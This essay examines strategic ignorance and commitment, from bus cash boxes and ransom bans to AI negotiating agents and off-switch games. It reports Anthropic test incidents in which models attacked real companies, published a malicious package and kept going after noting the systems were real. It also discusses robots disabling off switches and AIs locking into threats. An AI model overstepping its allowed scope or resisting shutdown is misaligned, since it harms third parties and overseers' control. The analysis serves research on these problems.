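Helpers who hadn't checked the cost returned 48.7% of the money on average, compared with 43.5% for those who had, so not checking was a sign of a more trustworthy person. But Engeler and Raihani found only mixed evidence that observers placed more trust in helpers who hadn't checked.

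The small reward for not checking makes some sense given the payoffs. An observer who sent all 10p could expect about 14.6p back from a helper who hadn't checked and 13.1p from one who had. Both were profitable, since he broke even if she returned a third. In the envelope game, not looking is rewarded most when the partner would leave anyone who looked, and few observers here had reason to leave a helper who checked.

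The experiment also tests only whether not looking reveals a person's character, not whether it protects her from temptation. When the helper decided how much to return, she already knew everything relevant to that choice, whether or not she had checked the earlier cost.

What people infer from someone's ignorance also depends on what she does. Engeler and Raihani let other participants pay to punish the stranger who had kept the money. Punishers who hadn't checked the cost were no more trustworthy than those who had. Checkers and non-checkers differed in trustworthiness only among people who decided not to punish. Someone who punishes without checking the cost may be committed to fairness, or may just enjoy hurting people.

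### Locked cash boxes and slow safes

Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples restrict what delegates can do. Around 1970, many American bus companies began to require exact fares, which passengers dropped into a locked box that the driver couldn't open. Robberies of drivers fell sharply. Pharmacies similarly keep drugs such as opioids in safes that open only some minutes after an employee enters the code.

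Both devices work like the time lock on a bank vault, because a robber has little reason to threaten an employee who can't obey. But he might also stay away because he expects to get less, which would deter him even if every driver could hand over whatever was on board.

Bus robberies might fall because the driver can't hand over the money or because robbers expect to take less. Suppose one bus carries $100 in a locked box that the driver can't open, and another carries $10 in an open tray because a collector removes the rest every hour. A threat fails on the first bus because the driver can't obey it. On the second, it works but gets the robber only $10. If robberies fell equally on both buses, we could conclude that robbers respond to what they expect to take, but not that the driver's inability matters in itself.

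When buses began requiring exact fares, drivers lost access to the money they collected and no longer needed to carry change. Because both changes happened at once, a count of robberies before and after can't show how much of the fall came from each. A better test would compare buses with locked boxes to buses whose drivers carried little cash but could still hand it over.

Such a count can also exaggerate the benefit. Robbers who give up on bus drivers may turn to passengers or small shops, so an evaluation has to include those targets. Nationwide crime trends also affect the count, and the only way to allow for them is to track similar bus routes or pharmacies that didn't change their system.

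The restriction does the most harm when the robber doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it. A driver without a key can't protect himself by handing over the fares. In a pharmacy, a robber who decides to wait for the safe to open may hold the staff and customers for several minutes longer. Warning notices on the bus or the pharmacy door reduce this danger, and deterrence requires them under either explanation. The harm to honest customers is smaller. Passengers without the right coins overpay or miss the bus, and patients wait for their medicine.

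### Families and public bodies that may not pay

In 1991, Italy required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family so that the family couldn't pay a ransom. The family was as rich as before but lost access to its money, so the law is a purer case of deliberate incapacity than the exact-fare bus, which also carried less cash.

It is still hard to say how much the law achieved. Kidnapping for ransom in Italy had peaked in the late 1970s, long before the freeze, so the low numbers in the 1990s may partly continue an earlier decline. The police were also pursuing kidnappers by other means. Families that hoped to pay had a new reason not to report the crime, so official figures could fall faster than kidnappings did.

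For the freeze to work as a commitment, kidnappers also had to believe that a family whose assets were frozen couldn't pay. Relatives might borrow from friends or use money the magistrates hadn't found. Kidnappers who expected this might have been deterred because the ransom would be smaller, not because they thought payment was impossible. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what ransoms kidnappers demanded and received before and after 1991, including in unreported cases.

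The people the law harmed are easier to identify than those it protected. Once kidnappers had taken someone, the freeze could no longer deter that crime, and it denied the family what might have been the surest way to save him. The benefit was shared by everyone who might have been kidnapped later. Families that secretly paid did what nearly any family would want to do, so the state had to impose the restriction instead of relying on families to adopt it.

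Governments have since applied the same reasoning to *ransomware*, software that criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand money to release it. In the early 2020s, North Carolina and Florida passed laws banning public bodies from paying. In 2025, the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure.

These bans limit discretion instead of capability. A town council could still send the money, but its officials would be breaking the law. An attacker who doubts that they will obey, or who hopes that the government will make an exception for a hospital, still has a reason to attack. Many attackers also choose victims for their weak security and may not know that a particular victim is covered by a ban. Even a perfectly credible ban wouldn't deter an attacker who had never heard of it or who could sell the stolen data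 instead.

A fall in attacks on public bodies wouldn't by itself show that a ban on ransom payments worked, because criminals might have moved to private companies, which can still pay. The natural comparison is with similar public bodies in places without a ban. It should cover the severity of attacks as well as their number, because a council that can't pay may lose records for good, and residents may go without services while it rebuilds its systems.

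## Would competing AI developers restrict their agents to gain credibility?

A state can forbid a town council to pay a ransom, but an AI developer would have to choose such a restriction for itself and bear the cost. Suppose a firm can limit its agent in a way that costs it *c* in lost ability. With probability *v*, the other side notices the limit and believes it. If it does, there is a probability *r* that it changes its behaviour, which is worth *g* to the firm. The restriction pays if

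*v* × *r* × *g* > *c*.

If the reaction is worth 10 and each probability is one half, the firm should give up no more than 2.5 to get it. Most models in earlier sections assume both probabilities are 1.

The principal is usually the shop or traveller who uses the agent, not the developer, and the developer gains from restricting the agent only if such customers will pay more for a restricted one. The developer may also be selling the same model to the people those customers bargain with. Still, a developer could in principle be a good third party to a commitment. Unlike the third party to Schelling's house bet, a developer with millions of customers would gain little by lifting a limit for one of them and might lose the trust of the rest.

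### What a weaker negotiator costs

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In two of four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. The owners didn't notice the difference and rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

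Larger models from one family also got better prices in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), both as buyers and as sellers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the most capable never did. But ability didn't always determine who gained. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models.

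These experiments give an idea of *c*, but they provide little evidence about the benefit of being known to be weak. In *Project Deal*, nobody announced who was using Haiku, so nobody could respond to that information.

A firm that wanted credibility would probably do better with a capable model with narrowly limited authority. For weak models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects loss-making contracts. A buyer's agent with such a check is like Schelling's agent whose directors can't meet, because it can't pay more than the limit however persuasive the seller is. But the check improves the buyer's bargaining position only if the seller knows that it exists and that nobody will switch it off.

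*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) provides some evidence that firmness helps. It reports 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something another held, and the holders that refused the opening request lost least. This doesn't show that a commitment helped them, since a holder that refuses once can still give way later, and models that refuse may also bargain better in other ways.

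Owners can also change what the agent wants. Liang and Xu found that the patience written into an agent's instructions explained most of the differences in how the two sides divided the gains. An owner in a hurry can therefore tell its agent to bargain patiently. In the experiment, though, both agents knew how patient the other was. A real seller can't read the buyer's instructions and has little reason to believe an agent that claims it can wait.

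### Should the agent know its owner's limit?

A negotiator's *reservation price* is the worst price it would accept. An agent given its owner's reservation price may reveal it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models as negotiators for a simulated person, over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. Each model was given the person's reservation price and had a duty to keep it confidential. They disclosed it in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

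The opponent in these tests followed a fixed script. If it learned the limit, it offered exactly that and never changed its offer. To measure how much disclosing the limit reduces an agent's gain, Liu used a simple rule-following agent. On average, it captured 70% of the gain that a faithful agent could have won, but it captured none when it added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else. Liu notes that the script is harsher than today's models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

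Telling an agent to keep information secret seems an unreliable remedy. In a test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the owner of a used car asks for $15,000, tells her agent she would take $12,000, and orders it not to reveal this. The buyer opens by asking for her lowest price. Liu tried better instructions and a software filter on one model, and neither did much to raise the share of negotiations that the agent handled properly.

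An agent that doesn't know its side's limit can't reveal it. But the agents in all these experiments knew the limit, so the results show the harm a leak can do but not whether withholding the limit would help.

A buyer can gain by giving her agent a false limit if the agent is likely enough to leak the true one. Suppose she would pay up to 100, and the seller's lowest price has a 75% chance of being 60 and a 25% chance of being 90. If her agent knows her limit and reveals it, the seller charges 100 and she gains nothing. If the agent keeps the secret and splits the difference, it pays 80 or 95, and she gains 16.25 on average. If she instead tells the agent that its limit is 80, and it reveals that, the seller charges 80 when his lowest price is 60 and walks away when it is 90, so she gains 15 on average. The false limit is therefore better if the agent would leak the true one more than about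 8% of the time.

That calculation assumes the seller believes that 80 is the agent's real limit. If buyers often set such limits, he would treat the figure as an opening position and tell the agent to ask the buyer for more. In Liu's tests, consulting its principal took an agent only one turn. A limit commits the buyer only if she has made herself hard to reach, as Schelling's directors were.

Giving the agent no figure might not work either. In a study by Chen and Huang, cited by Liang and Xu, AI suppliers bargaining with human retailers needed a stated minimum profit to behave stably.

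### Do present models react to ignorance?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and the seller named prices at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Sometimes both knew the other's price limit, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did.

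When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the gain with all five models, whereas standard theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agents gave way towards the uninformed agents' ambitious opening offers.

When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers got between 46% and 60% of the gain. When the seller alone learned the buyer's limit, its share fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. The buyer's instructions didn't mention that the seller knew its limit, so the buyer had nothing to react to. By Neyman's result, such hidden knowledge couldn't have hurt the sellers in equilibrium, so they seem to have lost by using good information badly. That matters for anyone who sees the result as a reason to send an ignorant delegate.

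A firm that relies on this mistake could lose its advantage at the next model update. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible as an informed seller. The average price rose by 35% of the total gain from trade with one training method and by 47% with a second, which brought it slightly above what the good was worth to the buyer. Both trained sellers also became less honest and closed fewer deals.

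Newer models can still do worse with more information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each named a price once. Agents running on Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values. The gains fell because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, which made many worthwhile trades fail.

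The effect of exact information varies with the model and the task. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact information reduced GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, exact information helped nine of the ten models. These comparisons also change what every participant knows at once. A marketplace operator could do that, but a single developer could restrict only its own customers' agents.

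A restriction works as a commitment only if the opponent notices it, works out what it implies and acts accordingly. Models can fail at the last step. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored how strong their bargaining position was, and they conceded more when it was strong than when it was weak. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple detectors to identify what three openly available models had inferred about hidden facts in a game, such as an opponent's strategy. The models often failed to use these inferences, and acting optimally on them would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. Against such an opponent, *r* may be low even if the restriction is real and easy to verify.

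### Agents that set prices

Pricing software meets the first two conditions more easily. Shops' programs already react to each other's prices, and anyone can measure how often a rival changes its prices. Brown and MacKay's study of retailers showed that slower software can go with weaker competition. But a shop that benefits from slow software can buy faster software at any time. Its gain also comes partly from customers who pay more.

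A developer that supplies competing shops has a different incentive. In the earlier example, two firms earned a combined 2.29 when one was slow, compared with 2 when both were fast. If the developer could charge for the difference, it would want to sell a slow program to one shop and a fast one to the other. This restriction would be meant to influence competitors, and competition authorities would have good reason to object to it.

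Language models make such a restriction harder to verify. Erdogan and colleagues cite pricing experiments in which models colluded and their behaviour changed with the wording of their instructions. An owner could therefore change how the agent sets prices without changing the model, so attestation would have to cover the instructions as well as the program.

### An adviser that can't keep quiet

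Knowledge can also do harm when an AI only gives advice. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), a defender faces an attacker, and an AI whose goal is to help the defender has information that she lacks.

In one example, the world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess. The attacker chooses L or R at the same time, so he doesn't see the defender's choice, but he knows whether she has an AI adviser. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

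| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so she declines. The attacker expects this and chooses R, which gives her 3. With the AI, she privately learns the state and guesses correctly. The attacker expects that too and chooses L, which gives her 2. The AI therefore lowers her payoff by 1 and leaves the attacker's unchanged at 1.

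She would be better off if the AI kept quiet and the attacker knew it. But whatever the attacker does, telling her the state raises her payoff by 1, so an AI that acts in her interest will always tell her. Mattsson and colleagues point out that she could get her payoff of 3 back if the AI could commit to saying nothing useful. Keeping the AI from knowing the state would have the same effect, if the attacker could verify that it didn't know.

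In the second example, the AI speaks in public and can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the AI, the attacker can't tell which, so he makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. If the AI knows she is strong, it will prove it, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. If the AI stays silent, the attacker therefore infers that she is weak and makes a major attack, and she gets −10. With the AI, she gets −3.5 on average.

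Competition between developers would make this kind of silence hard to maintain. Suppose, in the first example, that the attacker can't tell which assistant a defender uses. He chooses L if he thinks more than half of defenders have advice. If one developer restricts its assistant while 60% of defenders get advice from its competitors, the attacker chooses L against everyone. The competitors' customers get 2, and the restricted assistant's customers get 1. Even if every developer restricted its assistant and the attacker went back to R, each defender could raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by secretly getting advice elsewhere. Mattsson and colleagues note that market pressure discourages developers from limiting what honest users can get from a model.

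The payoffs in both examples are invented to prove that the effect is possible, and they don't indicate how often real advice has it.

Most of the article's other results concern zero-sum games, where whatever the defender gains the attacker loses, and they address a different problem, which is that public advice also reaches the attacker. Suppose two people each search one of two places for a treasure, and share it if both find it. Each can expect half. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she can expect three-quarters, but if it tells both, she can again expect only half. The main theorem extends this to calculation. If an AI publishes enough for the defender to work out her best strategy in every such game, an attacker who is at least as good at calculating can work out his own. Once he knows her best strategy, he usually only has to solve a set of linear equations to find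 his.

These results give developers a reason to choose carefully who receives advice. In another of the article's examples, the AI raises the defender's payoff from a half to three-quarters by publishing only the facts that she can use and the attacker can't. But the results for zero-sum games don't strengthen the case for restricting an AI to gain credibility because, as Schelling observed, ignorance gives no advantage in such games.

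### What developers restrict now

Developers restrict what their models will do and who can use them. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety rules. Axios reported the same month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Mattsson and colleagues mention that Anthropic has also initially released some of its most advanced models only to approved users. They treat this as a way to ensure advice reaches defenders and not attackers.

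These limits are meant to prevent misuse, as was the removal of biological-threat data that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Such a limit works whether or not anyone believes in it beforehand, because a criminal who has never heard of it still gets a refusal. It can also allow exceptions. OpenAI said in its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

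A restriction meant to influence a competitor would need nearly the opposite design. The competitor would have to know about it, and the developer would have to find it hard to relax, even for customers it trusted. None of the works discussed here describes a developer that limited an agent to change what a competitor would do. Published reasons can't rule out a second motive, since a company that restricts a model for safety may also welcome its rivals' response. But if OpenAI had limited Astra to convince rivals that it was committed to a course of action, its plan to loosen those limits would make little sense.

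## What would such restrictions cost in safety?

A developer deciding whether to restrict an agent will consider the abilities the agent would lose, but has less reason to consider the harm the restricted agent might do to other people.

Suppose a developer can make a commitment by restricting its agent, and the commitment is worth 10 to the developer if a competitor believes it, which has a probability of 0.8. The restricted agent also has a 5% chance of an accident costing 400 that a flexible agent would avoid. The developer would bear a fifth of that cost, and customers, other firms and bystanders would bear the rest. On average, the commitment is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the developer, and its share of the expected loss is 0.05 × 80 = 4, so the developer restricts the agent. But the total expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20, which is more than the commitment is worth to the developer.

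The restriction leaves people as a whole 12 worse off if the developer's 8 is all new value, and more than 12 worse off if part of the 8 comes out of the competitor's profits. A developer that had to bear more than 40% of the loss would leave its agent flexible, so liability law could change the decision. The 5% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a developer can learn from past deals what a commitment earns but may never have seen the accident.

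### An agent with the wrong picture

An agent denied information may not notice that its instructions no longer fit the situation. For example, if a hospital's buying agent knows its price limit but not what the goods are for, it will keep refusing higher prices even after the hospital has run out of a medicine.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that did not know they had internet access. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the exercises as a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where the models could look. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its outside testing partner. In six of the 141,006 runs that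 Anthropic later reviewed, models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

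Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections and the system's date was in 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's network.

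The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after noticing that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

The incidents show how a gap in an agent's knowledge can distort the rest of its reasoning, though nobody had kept these models ignorant to make a threat credible. Anthropic didn't know about the internet connection either. Mythos 5 took a true date as evidence that its world was fake, presumably because its training data ended earlier. Opus 4.7's behaviour shows that an agent may not stop even once it knows the truth. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison of the models. Anthropic also wrote the account itself, and published it while still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

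Ignorance and inability had very different effects here, although they are equivalent under Gossner's result for games written as tables. Disconnecting the machines would have protected the three organisations, but telling the models that the machines were disconnected did not. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck similarly argued in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that limits on an agent belong in the infrastructure and shouldn't depend on how the model interprets its situation.

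### A threat that nobody can call off

An agent without discretion will carry out a threat even when a false report triggers it. Suppose a firm's agent will permanently cut off any partner that copies the firm's data, and its detector has a 1% chance each month of wrongly reporting copying. Over a year, the agent has about an 11% chance of cutting off an innocent partner. A manager could investigate the report and keep the partner, but the threat may be credible only because no manager can intervene.

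The stakes are far higher with nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that, in theory, a threat to launch them automatically could be more credible than one that leaves the decision to people, because leaders have less opportunity to back down. It also hypothesizes that the automated threat would make people in the threatened country more alarmed, more willing to spend money on their armed forces and less willing to disarm. If so, automation would add to the danger, because an accidental launch could provoke a better armed opponent.

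### A developer that doesn't look

A developer that followed Crémer's reasoning would judge by results and avoid finding out why something went wrong. Anthropic did the opposite, and found its three incidents by reading old test records. It began on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April. According to Anthropic, the two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything, so it could not have relied on complaints to find the problem.

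Crémer's argument applies better to a developer's suppliers than to its models, because a supplier can fear losing a contract. A developer might therefore monitor a testing company less closely. But Anthropic concluded that outside testing systems need the same increased monitoring as its own, and that both it and Irregular could have checked the records more thoroughly.

Closer monitoring finds faults sooner, but it also uncovers the excuses that make a client forgiving. The developer could ask a separate safety team to read the records and report only dangerous faults to the people who renew the contract. Those people could still refuse to hear excuses, though keeping the two groups apart would be difficult after a serious accident.

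### Committing too early

The risks increase if each agent wants to commit before the others do. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents he calls *consequentialists*, which choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past misbehaviour led to the present situation. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

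An agent like this gains by committing before it learns what others have committed to, since it can't adapt to a commitment it doesn't know about. *The Commitment Races problem* points out that all such agents would benefit from learning more about the world and each other first, but each benefits from committing earlier. In Kokotajlo's example, two very capable AIs each resolve to punish bullying. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a reasonable demand, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

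The disagreement can arise when the two sides follow different but respectable rules of fair division. Suppose two AIs have to share 10 hours of computing time, and the second can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each 5 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets their gains in proportion to the most each could have got, 10 and 5, so the first gets 6.67 and the second 3.33. If the first has bound itself to accept no less than 6.67 and the second no less than 5, they can't agree, although each asks only for what it considers fair.

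One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early leaves them less time to think it through. Another objection is that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have less reason to care about its reputation.

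The target of an unfair demand also has a defence. If an even split of 10 is fair and someone demands 6, she can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The other side then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so someone who anticipates this response has no reason to demand 6. But an agent that bound itself before learning how she would respond may make the demand anyway, and then both get nothing about one time in six. She also needs the other side to understand her idea of fairness, and the two AIs sharing computing time lacked that understanding.

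In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape the problem by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. This is strategic ignorance again, so the superintelligence would choose its commitment without knowing much about whom it will affect. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving only the claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

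Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and nobody in this exchange offered experimental evidence. Courts and reputations also restrain companies. His argument is more worrying for AI systems that can rewrite themselves than for the firms that build them.

### When a weaker agent is safer

A less able agent can do less damage, but how much less depends on which abilities it lacks. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which less skilled models might not have found. The Claude models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so removing only their most advanced hacking skills would probably have made little difference.

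Uncertainty about what people want can also make an agent safer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without being sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and only the human knows which. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, it acts only when the action is good, which is worth 7 on average. The robot therefore waits. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never harms someone deciding alone, because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good.

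The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot waits only if *e* is at most 30%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it waits only if *e* is at most 5%. A robot that is completely sure has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes that is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

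*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first communicates her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful.

The robot also defers less if it has other ways to learn what the human wants. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that it might then prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself and decide afterwards. This is an argument for limiting what an agent can learn without asking people. But the same article describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that may not rely on ignorance. His agents would have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter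 time, so they would not need to be uncertain about their goals.

### When a less informed AI defers less

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption but still had the human and the AI share the same aims. They found that an AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer to one who knows nothing that it doesn't. They also proved that telling the AI less doesn't always make it defer more.

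In their example, an AI can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code or leave the code alone. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the AI can see how many bugs there are. The six combinations of skill level and number of bugs are equally likely. The table shows what the attempt is worth to both of them in each case, and leaving the code alone is worth zero.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
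|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

When there are many bugs, the AI should go ahead without asking, because its attempt helps both novice and expert programmers. Otherwise it should ask, so that a novice can accept and an expert can refuse. This plan is worth 1.83 on average. If the AI can't distinguish some bugs from many, asking every time is worth 1.5, but asking only when there are few bugs is worth 1.67. The less informed AI therefore asks a third of the time instead of two-thirds, and it sometimes goes ahead when an expert would have been right to refuse.

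Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, the AI always asks when the human knows only the first digit of her software's version number, but asks only half the time when she knows the full number. Letting the AI send her a message can have the same effect, unless it can tell her everything it has observed.

These examples show that the effect is possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often it arises in practice. They assume that there is a single decision, that the human is rational and that consulting her doesn't itself reduce the payoff. Deferring less isn't necessarily bad in their model, because it gives the human the highest average payoff, but it becomes dangerous if that payoff leaves out something she cares about. Still, a developer that keeps an agent ignorant to influence a competitor can't assume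 that the agent will also become easier to control.

### Exceptions and overrides

A developer could try to avoid the worst accidents by letting the agent abandon its commitment in an emergency. Suppose this exception prevents 80% of the expected loss in the opening example. The total loss falls from 20 to 4, and the developer's share falls from 4 to 0.8. But the competitor may hope to exploit the exception, so it is less likely to believe the commitment.

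If the probability of belief falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the developer expects 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 with the exception, slightly more than the 4 it expects without it. Counting everyone's losses, the exception improves the result from −12 to 1. If the probability falls below 0.48, the developer does better with the rigid commitment, but the exception would still be far better for people as a whole.

An exception weakens a commitment least when neither side can fake or cause the event that triggers it. A flood is a good trigger, which is why an employer can accept one as an excuse without weakening her threat of dismissal. Harm to customers is a worse trigger, because a competitor trying to escape the threat might exaggerate the harm or even cause it.

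Human override is harder to confine, because the other side can appeal to whoever controls it. Schelling's buyer would lose his advantage if the seller could telephone the directors. How much an override weakens a commitment depends on what it allows. An off switch is compatible with a commitment to refuse something. If a buying agent can't pay more than a fixed price and a person can only switch it off, the seller gains nothing by persuading her to do so, unless she can quickly start another agent with a higher limit. But an off switch undermines a commitment to punish someone, because the other side wants the agent threatening to retaliate to be switched off.

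Another approach is to reduce the harm done when threats are carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers agents that treat an invented harm as seriously as a real one. Suppose a criminal threatens to delete a firm's records unless its agent pays. If the agent treats the loss of a worthless file as equally serious, the criminal can threaten that file instead and expect the same response. If the agent then refuses to pay, the firm loses only the worthless file. The criminal is no worse off, so he has less reason to resist the change than if the agent had committed never to pay. But he has to believe that the agent treats both threats alike, and the firm may still pay.

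*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explores how AI systems that can respond to each other's inner workings might limit the damage when bargaining fails. The two AIs sharing computing time could, for instance, keep their demands but arrange for each to get 3 hours if those demands are incompatible. That would be better for both than getting nothing, though each might then be more willing to hold out.
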